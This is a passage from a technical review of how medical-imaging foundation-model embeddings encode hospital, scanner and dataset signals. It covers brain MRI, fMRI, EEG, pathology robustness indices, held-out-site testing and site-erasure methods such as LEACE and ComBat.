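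In the deep stages, the site score kept between 95 and 99.8 percent of its value. On a single split, it fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for the CT-pretrained encoder and from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained one. These three attributes therefore explain little of the signal.

The adjustment cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded. Participants at one site may have moved their heads more, which blurs the scan. It also removes only the kinds of relationship its formula can represent. A straight-line correction for age would leave behind part of age's effect on a trait that changes quickly in childhood and slowly afterwards. Scanning the same people at several sites, as Yamashita and colleagues did, would be a much stronger test, but ABIDE has no such scans.

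Another approach is to measure how well people's attributes identify the source without any scan. Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) did this in *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, as part of a Name That Dataset test on brain scans. They collected scans of 35,320 people from 17 studies, cut the two largest studies to about the size of the third largest, and used mainly healthy participants for the test. Their classifier received the volumes and thicknesses of brain structures, measured by standard software, rather than images.

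The classifier identified the correct study 71.5 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 5.9 percent of the time, or 7.8 percent allowing for the studies' different sizes. A classifier given only each person's age and sex scored 37.9 percent. Differences in whom the studies recruited therefore made them partly recognizable, but the brain measurements made them much easier to identify.

The 33.6-point gap can't be attributed to the equipment alone, because people of the same age and sex can still differ in education, health and other ways that affect the brain. The classifier's errors also suggest a mixture of causes. It often confused studies with similar participants, such as several studies of children and adolescents. It almost never confused the Human Connectome Project, which scanned everyone at one site under a strict protocol, with any other study.

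This result complements the tiny-image control. Head position and raw scan brightness could have helped Rahbar's probe, but Wachinger and colleagues gave their classifier neither. Measurements that were supposed to describe only anatomy still contained information about the source.

### Models of brain activity

Functional MRI, or fMRI, records changes in blood oxygen over time as a sign of brain activity. Researchers often summarize a recording by its *connectivity*, the correlations between the signals of each pair of brain regions.

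Rahbar predicted site from raw connectivity in 534 ABIDE participants with a score of 0.81, age with 0.51, diagnosis with 0.29 and sex with 0.14. Passing the data through untrained layers reduced the site score to 0.65 after one layer and 0.36 after five, while the age score fell almost to zero. An untrained network can therefore lose a biological signal and still retain some information about site.

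*Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (Tao, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested two pretrained fMRI models, BrainLM and SwiFT, whereas Rahbar tested none. The data came from collections for research on schizophrenia (FBIRN), attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD-200) and autism (ABIDE I). *Batch effects* are differences between groups of measurements that come from how the measurements were made. The table gives accuracy for logistic regression, not corrected for chance.

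| Collection | Features | Site accuracy | Diagnosis accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBIRN, 7 sites | BrainLM | 54.6% | 48.5% |
| | SwiFT | 44.3% | 65.0% |
| | Connectivity | 34.0% | 74.2% |
| ADHD-200, 9 sites or batches | BrainLM | 93.9% | 65.4% |
| | SwiFT | 88.6% | 70.2% |
| | Connectivity | 73.7% | 66.2% |
| ABIDE I, 17 sites | BrainLM | 84.5% | 52.1% |
| | SwiFT | 88.7% | 47.9% |
| | Connectivity | 67.3% | 64.1% |

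In every collection, site was easier to predict from either model than from connectivity. Connectivity predicted diagnosis better in FBIRN and ABIDE I, while SwiFT was slightly better in ADHD-200.

The ADHD-200 diagnosis figures are weaker evidence than they appear. By the study's counts, 64 percent of participants did not have ADHD, so always answering "no" would be right 64 percent of the time. Two sites contributed no patients, and guessing the more common diagnosis at each site would be right for 67 percent of participants. BrainLM's 65.4 percent is therefore no evidence that it captures anything about ADHD.

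Some of the site differences are hard to attribute to hardware. One university in Beijing supplied three batches of ADHD-200 scans, made with identical scanners and settings, yet the third batch formed a distinct cluster in BrainLM's embeddings. Participants in that batch were all male and older on average than those in the other two. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the clusters overall, but an unrecorded difference in procedure or recruitment could explain the third batch's cluster.

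Tao and colleagues conclude that the foundation models amplify batch effects. Their data support only the weaker claim that the embeddings retain more site information than connectivity does. Connectivity is calculated from correlations, which don't depend on the overall strength of each region's signal, so it discards one difference between scanners. An untrained copy of BrainLM might preserve that difference too, but the team did not test one. They also reduced every set of features to its 20 main directions of variation before training the classifiers, which favours whatever varies most and may have removed subtler signs of disease.

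### Recordings from electrodes

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) probed five pretrained EEG encoders to test whether they could distinguish recordings in a public dementia dataset of 88 people from 1,187 recordings made at a hospital in Seoul. The AUC was 1.000 for every encoder, and it stayed at 1.000 when Zare used 88 recordings from each source, so the difference in dataset size did not explain the result.

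When Zare shuffled the dataset labels, the average AUC fell to between 0.488 and 0.506. The shuffle guards against errors in the procedure, such as a leak of the answers into the test. Unlike a control task, it does not measure how well the probe can memorize, because a shuffled label on a new recording is unpredictable however much the probe has memorized.

Perfect separation is less surprising because the two sources had been filtered and cleaned differently, and their countries' power grids run at different frequencies, which can leave different electrical noise in the recordings. For one encoder, REVE, Zare restricted both sources to the same frequency range and put every short segment on a common scale, and the AUC was still 0.999. Other differences in equipment, processing, patients and diagnoses remained, and Zare does not claim to separate their effects.

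Zare used untrained encoders only for the clinical tasks. Pretrained REVE detected seizures with an AUC of 0.793, while untrained copies averaged 0.691. The untrained copies did better at distinguishing healthy people, people with mild cognitive impairment and people with dementia in the Seoul recordings, scoring 0.667 against 0.570 for the pretrained model. The seizure result shows that this kind of control can reveal a benefit from pretraining, which Rahbar's clinical comparisons could not establish.

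The strongest signal in an embedding may also come from the person being recorded. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) examined three encoders on four datasets in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*. In all 12 combinations, the share of the embeddings' variance associated with the person's identity was 13 to 89 times as large as in random numbers.

Part of this signal is physiological. EEG contains a broad background whose strength falls with frequency, and whose shape differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. Removing this background reduced a probe's accuracy at identifying people by 9 to 19 percentage points for two of the encoders, but had no measurable effect for REVE. In a dataset with only one recording per person, an identity probe may also pick up that day's electrode placement, which is part of the apparatus.

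Any probe for a clinical attribute must therefore be tested on people who are not in its training set. An earlier evaluation on a chronic-stress dataset allowed the same people in both sets and reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90 on its best split. When Lin and colleagues made sure no person appeared in both, the three encoders scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing.

### What a high score establishes

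Tao and colleagues ran an experiment that distinguishes whether embeddings contain site information from whether a classifier uses it. They used SwiFT's embeddings of ADHD-200 participants from two sites, the first Beijing batch and KKI, an American site. A classifier trained on patients and healthy participants from both sites diagnosed 60.8 percent of new people correctly, which is worse than always answering "healthy". Accuracy rose to 100 percent when all the healthy participants came from Beijing and all the patients from KKI, and also when the sites were swapped.

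SwiFT was frozen throughout, and a probe could tell the two sites apart perfectly even among healthy participants alone. The diagnostic classifier had access to the site information in every version of the experiment, but that information helped only when site predicted diagnosis. A high probe score therefore shows only that the information is present in the embedding.

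## Whether tissue or medical center organizes pathology embeddings

When an embedding encodes information about both the disease and the hospital, either may have more influence on which images are close together. Researchers in digital pathology, who study tissue on scanned microscope slides, have developed ways to measure which influence is stronger.

To make a slide, a laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and paraffin, then cuts a thin section. Both steps can leave artifacts typical of that laboratory. Technicians then stain the section with hematoxylin and eosin, whose colours depend on the recipe and timing. The scanner's calibration, resolution and file compression also affect the image.

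### Site signatures in the Cancer Genome Atlas

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public collection of more than 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognize which site had submitted a slide. They trained a separate network for each of six cancers, so the networks could not use the type of cancer to identify the site. The average AUC for distinguishing one site from the rest ranged from 0.964 to 0.998, depending on the cancer.

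A network that received only clinical characteristics, such as age, ancestry and tumor stage, had an average AUC of 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of the signature. *Stain normalization*, which adjusts a slide's colours towards a common standard, did not remove the signature. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 for all six cancers with every method the team tried.

To test whether staining alone could produce such scores, Howard and colleagues added an artificial staining artifact to some slides from a single hospital. A network distinguished the altered slides from the unaltered ones with an AUC of 1.00, or 0.934 after conversion to normalized greyscale. Because these scores are similar to those for the real signatures, they argue that staining and other technical differences are the main cause of those signatures. The experiment shows that staining could be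 the cause, but other differences could produce similar scores.

The signature also inflated the accuracy of other predictions. When no site supplied both training and test slides, the AUC for predicting a breast cancer patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. Of 56 characteristics that networks could predict with an ordinary split, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable. Tumor grade and other characteristics that pathologists can see under a microscope mostly remained predictable.

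*Biased data, biased AI* tested features from existing networks on TCGA slides. Features from a network trained only on non-medical pictures identified a slide's site with 70 percent accuracy. As with brain scans, a model can preserve much of the site's signature without learning from medical images. Features from a network of the same design, trained to classify TCGA's cancers, reached 86 percent. Some of that advantage may come from recognizing cancers, since the sites did not all supply the same types.

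### Counting neighbors

The *Robustness Index* compares the two signals directly. It comes from *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, in which de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined small image patches cut from slides. For each patch *i*, they found the *k* patches with the closest embeddings. If *y* is a patch's biological class and *c* its medical center, the index is

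*R*<sub>*k*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> **1**(*y*<sub>*j*</sub> = *y*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*j*</sub> **1**(*c*<sub>*j*</sub> = *c*<sub>*i*</sub>),

where *j* runs over the *k* neighbors of patch *i*, and **1**( ) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The index is therefore the number of neighbors with the same biology divided by the number from the same center.

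A later version leaves out neighbors that match the patch in both respects or in neither, because they cannot show which signal brought them close. It keeps two counts. SO is the number of neighbors with the same biology from another center, and OS is the number with other biology from the same center. Both are totals over all patches, and the index is

RI = SO / (SO + OS).

Suppose the ten nearest neighbors of a tumor patch from center A are as follows.

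| Neighbor | Number | Same biology? | Same center? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumor, center A | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Tumor, center B | 3 | Yes | No |
| Normal, center A | 1 | No | Yes |
| Normal, center B | 1 | No | No |

The first version gives (5 + 3) / (5 + 1), or 1.33. The later version gives 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, and unlike the first, it always lies between 0 and 1. The two versions agree on which signal dominates, because the first is above 1 and the later one is above 0.5 exactly when SO is larger than OS.

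If normal patches from center B replace the five tumor patches from center A, the first version rises to 3 and the second stays at 0.75, even though only three of the ten neighbors now have the right biology. Neither version measures how well a model recognizes tissue, so researchers need to report that separately.

### Errors that follow the center

De Jong and colleagues tested ten pathology foundation models on 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centers, with *k* set to 50. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. UNI2-h scored 0.93 and Phikon-v2 scored 0.74.

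They write that the index would approach infinity for a model that ignored the center and grouped patches perfectly by biology. The actual limit is lower, because some neighbors would still come from the same center by chance. Given the mix of cancers and centers in their data, about a quarter would, so such a model would score about 4. Placing the patches at random would give a score of about 1, so Virchow2's 1.2 is much closer to random placement than to the ideal.

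De Jong and colleagues also examined the mistakes of a nearest-neighbor classifier. The classifier might label a breast patch as colon because the closest colon patches come from the same hospital. The team calls such neighbors *same-center confounders*. All five centers supplied breast and colon patches, so if the center played no role, 20 percent of the misleading neighbors should come from the patch's own center. The share was higher for every model, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95 percent among the closest neighbors.

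This is evidence that the classifier relied on the center, since the center helped determine which wrong answer it gave. Classifiers that learn weights may have the same problem, since logistic regression failed more often on the patches for which neighbors from the same center had misled the first classifier. This second result is less convincing, because some patches may be hard for any classifier.

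### PathoROB

*Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) turned the index into a public benchmark called PathoROB, with four datasets covering 28 biological classes and 34 medical centers. The researchers tested 20 foundation models and found weaknesses in all of them. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.692.

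BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where part of the team works, describes a classifier that confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

Kömen and colleagues tried to correct the models without retraining them. They applied stain normalization to the images and used *batch correction* to remove differences between centers from the embeddings. These methods considerably reduced the risk of errors caused by the center, but did not eliminate it even when combined.

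Other results suggest that the benefit depends on the method and the data. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) tested ComBat, a batch correction method that shifts and rescales each center's features, in 48 combinations of model, classifier and dataset. A combined measure of accuracy and robustness fell in 34 of them and rose in 14.

*Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) found that Reinhard's stain normalization method was less effective than Macenko's at preventing classifiers from using the medical center as a shortcut. But Macenko's method may also remove some useful information. *Comparing Computational Pathology Foundation Models using Representational Similarity Analysis* (2025) reports that Macenko normalization made embeddings less specific to individual slides and, to a smaller degree, to diseases.

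### The best scores since

Researchers usually report the average index over three of the datasets. Camelyon contains lymph nodes with and without breast cancer, TCGA contains several types of cancer, and Tolkach-ESCA contains tissue from the esophagus. The table's scores come from *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues, 2026), except for HERO's, which come from *HERO* (Li, Amidi and colleagues, 2026). The first row is calculated for patches placed at random.

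| Model | Camelyon | TCGA | Tolkach-ESCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.019 | 0.619 | 0.768 | 0.469 |
| UNI2-h | 0.544 | 0.803 | 0.923 | 0.757 |
| Virchow2 | 0.799 | 0.822 | 0.954 | 0.858 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.862 | 0.838 | 0.959 | 0.886 |
| HERO | 0.836 | 0.884 | 0.956 | 0.892 |
| Mascaret | 0.907 | 0.893 | 0.972 | 0.924 |

Mascaret has the highest of these averages, 0.924. Filiot and colleagues made Mascaret by fine-tuning an existing model, Midnight-12k, to respond less to scanners and stains, which raised its average from 0.759. Midnight-12k was originally trained only on TCGA slides, which may have raised its TCGA score. But the largest gain was on Camelyon, from 0.478 to 0.907, and none of the fine-tuning data came from Camelyon's five centers.

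*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports averages of up to 0.909 after fine-tuning seven models on tissue stained and scanned in several ways. The study used the PathoROB index to choose which version of each model to keep, so these scores may be slightly inflated.

Li and colleagues trained a model called HERO from scratch on about 575,000 slides from one laboratory. It scored higher on the index than Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million slides, so more slides do not always make a model more robust. They also balanced the training patches so that common kinds of tissue did not dominate, but they did not isolate the effect of this balancing on the index.

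### What the index adds to a probe

Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, ran both kinds of test on 20 pathology models. On Camelyon, a nearest-neighbor probe recognized tumor tissue with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.93 for every model, and the medical center with at least 0.91. Every model therefore clearly encoded both, but the index ranged from 0.009 to 0.842. Virchow2 and Phikon-v2 had center accuracies of 0.957 and 0.999, but their indices were 0.806 and 0.019.

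Unlike the probe, the index shows whether tissue or center organizes the embeddings more strongly, but it adds less when the aim is only to rank models. Models with higher center accuracy almost always had a lower index (rank correlation −0.95), so the probe ranked them in nearly the same order.

Interpreting the index also requires a suitable baseline, because a model that captures little about either tissue or medical center will score close to 0.5 on Camelyon. A middling score may therefore reflect a weak embedding instead of a robust one. DINOv2, trained on ordinary photographs, scored 0.561 on this dataset, higher than 12 of the 20 pathology models, but it was the worst at recognizing tumor tissue.

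The baseline depends on the mix of classes and centers. If every combination of *K* classes and *C* centers has the same number of patches, random placement gives an index of (*C* − 1) / (*C* + *K* − 2). This is 0.5 for Camelyon, which has two classes and two centers, and 2/7, or about 0.29, for Tolkach-ESCA, which has six classes and three centers. A score of 0.5 would therefore be no better than random on Camelyon but well above random on Tolkach-ESCA. If one center supplied most of the tumors, the index would be even harder to interpret.

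The choice of *k* matters too. De Jong and colleagues used 50, and *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (2025) used 25. PathoROB finds the *k* at which each model's neighbors best predict the tissue, then uses the median of these values for all models. In Grisi and colleagues' tests, the median was 11 for Camelyon and 61 for Tolkach-ESCA.

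With only 11 neighbors per patch on Camelyon, most patches had no neighbor of either kind that the index counts, so only 10 to 46 percent of patches contributed to the score, depending on the model. Two models' scores can therefore describe different sets of patches, and those patches may not be typical.

### A margin for every image

Grisi and colleagues first tried giving closer neighbors more weight. No model's Camelyon score changed by more than 0.07, and the ranking hardly changed, so ignoring distance was not the index's main problem. The weighted version still left out every patch without an informative neighbor.

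Their second proposal, the *Cross-confounder Robustness Margin* (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find five neighbors of each informative kind. If *d*<sub>SO</sub> is the average distance to the five nearest patches with the same biology from another center, and *d*<sub>OS</sub> is the average distance to the five nearest with other biology from the same center, the margin is

CRoMa = (*d*<sub>OS</sub> − *d*<sub>SO</sub>) / (*d*<sub>OS</sub> + *d*<sub>SO</sub>).

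If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2. The margin is positive when biology dominates around that patch and negative when the medical center does.

The median margins on Camelyon ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. Virchow2 and another model, CONCH, shared the highest median, but 12.9 percent of patches had a zero or negative margin with Virchow2, compared with 22.5 percent with CONCH. A single average would not show that difference, which matters if those patches come mostly from one disease or hospital.

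The researchers also tested whether the margin predicts how much classifiers rely on the center. They trained linear classifiers on the embeddings while gradually making the center more predictive of the tissue, then tested them on balanced data from the same centers. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 across three datasets. The older index did almost as well, at 0.86 to 0.92. The margin's main advantage over the index is therefore that it identifies individual patches at risk.

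### Scanner, laboratory or patient

Both measures need labels for the biology and the center, so they cannot detect a shortcut based on a variable nobody recorded. Like other site labels, the center label also combines differences in equipment with differences in patients.

When Filiot and colleagues mapped Phikon-v2's embeddings of Camelyon, patches from the three centers that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster. The other two centers each used a different scanner, and each formed its own cluster. This suggests that the scanner influences the embeddings, because the first three centers should also have separated if staining or patients were the main cause. With only five centers, though, the match between clusters and scanners could be a coincidence.

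Differences within a center can be just as visible. Ebbert and Della Corte studied one prostate tissue slide from each of nine patients at one Dutch hospital. For seven models, between 55 and 64 percent of a patch's 50 nearest neighbors came from the same slide, compared with 11 percent expected by chance. Because each patient had only one slide, this grouping could reflect the patient's tissue or how the laboratory prepared the slide. Rescanning the same slides on several devices would isolate the scanner's contribution.

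## Testing on an unseen site and erasing the site signal

Few datasets include rescans of the same slides or patients on different equipment. Without rescans, researchers can still hold out a whole site and test the model there. They can also erase the site signal from the embeddings and see whether the model gets better or worse.

### Pooled folds and held-out sites

In *cross-validation*, researchers divide a dataset into parts called folds. They train a model on all the folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat this until they have tested on every fold. *Pooled* cross-validation assigns patients to folds at random, so every site appears in both the training and the test data. *Leave-one-site-out* testing makes each site its own fold, so the model is always tested on a site absent from its training data.

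Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, compared the two on 460 MRI examinations from three scanners, called A, B1 and B2. Their models predicted the stage of liver fibrosis, or scarring, from 1 to 4 (cirrhosis). One model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used 198 measurements of shape, brightness and texture, most of them taken from a crop around the liver.

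Under pooled cross-validation, the forest detected cirrhosis in scanner B2's 73 patients with an AUC of 0.726. When the team trained it only on A and B1, its AUC on the same patients fell to 0.171. A score that far below 0.5 means the forest tended to rank healthier patients as sicker.

The team traced the gap to a software error. The program had placed the crop outside the liver in 115 of the 460 examinations, and 189 of the 198 measurements came out as zero. On scanners A and B1, 74 of the 93 patients with empty crops had cirrhosis (80 percent), compared with 52 percent of all patients on those scanners. On B2, none of the 22 patients with empty crops had cirrhosis. A forest trained on A and B1 could therefore learn that an empty crop means cirrhosis, which is wrong on B2.

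This rule alone nearly accounts for the score. B2 had 35 patients without cirrhosis, including the 22 with empty crops. If the forest ranks those 22 above every patient with cirrhosis and ranks the other 13 at random, its AUC is ½ × 13/35, or 0.186.

Pooled cross-validation hid the problem because the training data included some of B2's empty crops. The nine measurements that did not depend on the crop may have let the forest identify the scanner and apply the opposite rule there. The error had inflated the pooled result. After the team fixed it, the AUC on B2 was 0.568 with pooled folds and 0.519 with B2 held out.

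### Comparing patients only within a scanner

Cirrhosis was more common on some scanners than others, at 38 percent of examinations on A, 61 percent on B1 and 52 percent on B2. A model could therefore raise its AUC over all patients just by recognizing the scanner, as the pneumonia networks did with the hospital. To prevent this, Pritha and colleagues chose a *within-site concordance index* as their main measure before calculating it for any model:

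*C*<sub>w</sub> = Σ<sub>*s*</sub> Σ<sub>(*i*,*j*)</sub> (**1**(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> > *r*<sub>*j*</sub>) + ½ **1**(*r*<sub>*i*</sub> = *r*<sub>*j*</sub>)) / number of pairs.

Here *s* runs over the scanners, and (*i*, *j*) runs over all pairs of patients from scanner *s* in which patient *i* has the more advanced fibrosis. The model's risk scores for the two patients are *r*<sub>*i*</sub> and *r*<sub>*j*</sub>. The index is the share of these pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting as half.

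A model that only recognizes the scanner gives everyone on that scanner the same score. Every pair the index counts is then a tie, so the model gets 0.5, the same as guessing.

However, a false rule that works within one scanner can still score well on the index. The misleading AUC of 0.726 also came from comparing B2's patients only with each other. Exposing that rule required holding out the scanner as well.

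The team then checked whether pooled testing would miss other errors of this kind. They corrupted the measurements from one scanner in 24 ways, for example by setting some to zero, and recalculated the index for the forest. The index over all scanners never changed by more than 0.013 with pooled folds, but it fell by up to 0.090 with the corrupted scanner held out.

The choice of test also affected how the two models compared. When all three scanners were in the training data, the forest scored 0.723 and a deep neural network scored 0.750, a difference that could be due to chance. On held-out scanners, the forest scored 0.561 and the network 0.646, and the difference was statistically significant. The team had used B2 to check the models during earlier development, which makes this comparison less reliable, but the forest was also significantly worse when they left B2's results out.

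Even the better model was not ready to use on a new scanner. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, it was only as accurate on each held-out scanner as calling every patient free of cirrhosis. It ranked patients better than chance, but the cutoff did not work on those scanners.

### Decodability does not predict the loss

If recognizing the scanner caused these failures, models that encode the scanner more strongly should do worse on new scanners. Pritha and colleagues compared 13 sets of features, some of them adjusted to remove scanner differences. A second classifier could identify the scanner from every set, with AUCs between 0.857 and 1.000. The rank correlation between this AUC and the index on held-out scanners was −0.37, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.21), but 13 points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

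Sharma and Tapadiva (2026), in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, studied four public collections of white blood cell images, each made with different equipment. They trained probes on one collection to recognize five cell types. Probes on 15 frozen encoders had a macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the types) of at least 0.98 on new images from the same collection, but scored 34 to 72 percent lower on the others.

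For 11 of the encoders, they also trained a linear classifier to identify the collection, using equal numbers of each cell type from each collection. Its accuracy was between 0.990 and 1.000 for every encoder. The correlation between this accuracy and the loss on other collections was about −0.09, which means little by itself because the accuracies hardly varied. For the same reason, a collection probe is useless for choosing among these encoders.

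### Three possible causes of failure

In *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure*, Luu and Tuchinov (2026) studied why probes fail on new data. They collected 4,167 brain scans from 17 public datasets covering tumors, multiple sclerosis, stroke, epilepsy, neurodegenerative disease and healthy people. They compared eight *representations*, or ways of turning a scan into a list of numbers. These were a set of 26 simple image statistics, an untrained network and six pretrained networks.

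The probes had to recognize the *MRI sequence*, the program of radio pulses that determines which tissues look bright. The four sequences were T1, T1 with a contrast agent, T2 and FLAIR. A sequence is a scanner setting, which makes it an odd stand-in for a scan's content, but Luu and Tuchinov chose it because it was the only content label available for every scan in all 17 datasets. It is also easy to recognize, so missing information cannot explain a failure on a new dataset.

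The table gives balanced accuracies. The last two columns are averages over the ten datasets with more than one sequence. For the last column, the probe was trained on the other 16 datasets.

| Representation | Pretraining | Identifying the dataset | Sequence, same dataset | Sequence, unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image statistics | None | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| Untrained network | None | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
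| MedicalNet | MRI and CT | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.44 |
| SwinUNETR | CT | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| BrainIAC | Brain MRI | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| BrainFM | Brain MRI | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| 3DINO | MRI, CT and PET, many organs | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| SAM-Med3D | CT and MRI, many organs | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.69 |

Luu and Tuchinov considered three explanations for the low scores on unseen datasets: the representations encode the dataset, each dataset's embeddings are shifted as a whole, or the direction that separates the sequences differs between datasets.

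Suppose the embeddings are two-dimensional, and that T1 scans in the training data average (1, 0) and T2 scans average (−1, 0). The probe learns to predict T1 whenever the first number is positive. The table shows how it would do on three new datasets, before and after *centering*, which subtracts each dataset's own average from its embeddings.

| New dataset | T1 average | T2 average | Probe's answers | After centering |
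|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless shift | (1, 5) | (−1, 5) | Correct | Correct |
| Harmful shift | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | Always "T1" | Correct |
| Different direction | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | No better than guessing | No better than guessing |

In the first case, anyone could identify the new dataset from the second number, but the probe still works, so encoding the dataset is not enough to cause a failure. The results for real scans are consistent with this, since 3DINO was the best both at identifying the dataset and at recognizing sequences in unseen datasets.

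To test for a harmful shift, Luu and Tuchinov centered every dataset. Centering did not significantly change accuracy on unseen datasets for any representation. They also tried a version that gives each sequence equal weight in the average, so that a dataset with mostly T1 scans is not centered on its T1 scans. The results were almost the same.

### Measuring whether directions agree

That left the third explanation, which they tested with a measure of *direction consistency*. For each dataset *d*, they calculated the average embedding *μ*<sub>*d*,*m*</sub> of each sequence *m*, and then the center *c*<sub>*d*</sub>, which is the average of those averages. The offset *o*<sub>*d*,*m*</sub> = *μ*<sub>*d*,*m*</sub> − *c*<sub>*d*</sub> shows how a sequence differs from the rest of its own dataset. The consistency of a held-out dataset *h* is

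*C*(*h*) = average over *m* of cos(*o*<sub>*h*,*m*</sub>, *ō*<sub>*m*</sub>),

where *ō*<sub>*m*</sub> is the average offset of sequence *m* in the training datasets. The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

In the example, the training offset for T1 is (1, 0). Both shifted datasets also have a T1 offset of (1, 0), so their consistency is 1. The third dataset has an offset of (0, 1), so its consistency is 0. A dataset with a T1 average of (0.6, 0.8) and a T2 average of (−0.6, −0.8) would have a consistency of 0.6. The probe would still tend to be right, but with a smaller margin for error.

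On the real data, probes did better on held-out datasets with higher consistency. The rank correlation was 0.60 across 110 combinations of representation and dataset, including three control representations. Part of this correlation is expected because the consistency measure uses the held-out dataset's labels. Luu and Tuchinov therefore also measured how well the training datasets agreed with each other, without using the held-out data. Across the 11 representations, this agreement had a rank correlation of 0.69 with accuracy on unseen datasets (*p* = 0.02).

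Offsets that point in consistent directions are not enough for a probe to work on unseen datasets. BrainIAC had a consistency of 0.46, about the same as 3DINO's 0.45, but its probe scored only 0.50 on unseen datasets. Its offsets were small compared with the variation among scans of the same sequence.

Pritha and colleagues found a similar pattern in images of lymph nodes from four hospitals. They calculated the direction from normal tissue to tumor on one patient's slide and used it to rank patches from another patient's slide. The average AUC was 0.842 for the pathology encoder Phikon and 0.608 for DINOv2, though this comparison used only 11 slides. Phikon encoded the hospital slightly more strongly than DINOv2, yet it detected tumors better at unseen hospitals, with an AUC of 0.977 compared with 0.877.

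### Broad pretraining helped, brain scans alone did not

3DINO and SAM-Med3D, which were trained on scans of many organs, beat the untrained network on all ten held-out datasets. BrainIAC and BrainFM, which were trained only on brain scans, did not do significantly better than the untrained network. Luu and Tuchinov suggest that seeing many scanners and protocols forces a network to encode contrast in a common way, but this is still a hypothesis because they tested only two models of each type.

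The researchers ruled out some other explanations. A copy of 3DINO's network with random weights scored 0.50, so the advantage did not come from the network's design. BrainIAC and BrainFM had learned from scans with the skull removed, but they did worse than the other two even on datasets prepared that way. The method of scaling brightness did affect the scores. 3DINO fell from 0.72 to 0.62 with a different method, and MedicalNet rose from 0.44 to 0.60 with one like 3DINO's.

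The advantage did not extend to anatomy. When the probes predicted a person's sex in unseen datasets, 3DINO scored 0.65 and SAM-Med3D 0.69, while the other networks scored between 0.54 and 0.65. Guessing would score 0.50.

### How the removal methods work

If embeddings contain a site signal, a natural response is to remove it. *Erasure* methods delete the directions that reveal the site, while *harmonization* methods adjust the data so that sites become comparable. Researchers commonly use five:

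- *INLP*, or iterative nullspace projection, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier to predict the site, deletes the directions that the classifier uses, and repeats this with a new classifier.
- *LEACE* deletes all the information that a linear classifier could use to predict the site, in one step and with the smallest possible change to the embeddings.
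- *CORAL* rescales and mixes the features so that every dataset has the same averages, spreads and correlations.
- *Adversarial training* trains a network to transform the embeddings so that a second network can't identify the site.
- *ComBat* estimates how much each site shifts and stretches each feature, and reverses both.

LEACE relies on a theorem that Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove in *LEACE*. A linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess at predicting an attribute exactly when the average embedding is the same in every group. To make the averages equal, LEACE replaces each embedding *x* with

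*x* − *W*<sup>+</sup>*PW*(*x* − *x̄*),

where *x̄* is the overall average. The matrix *W* rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and *W*<sup>+</sup> undoes the rescaling. With 16 sites, the averages differ in at most 15 directions, so LEACE deletes at most 15.

ComBat models a measurement as *α* + *Xβ* + *γ* + *δε*. The first two terms give the value expected from facts such as age and sex, *γ* is the amount the site adds, and *δ* is the factor by which the site multiplies the remaining variation, *ε*. Suppose the expected thickness of someone's cortex is 2.5 mm, and the site adds 0.2 mm and doubles the variation. ComBat corrects a measurement of 3.1 mm to (3.1 − 2.5 − 0.2) / 2 + 2.5, or 2.7 mm.

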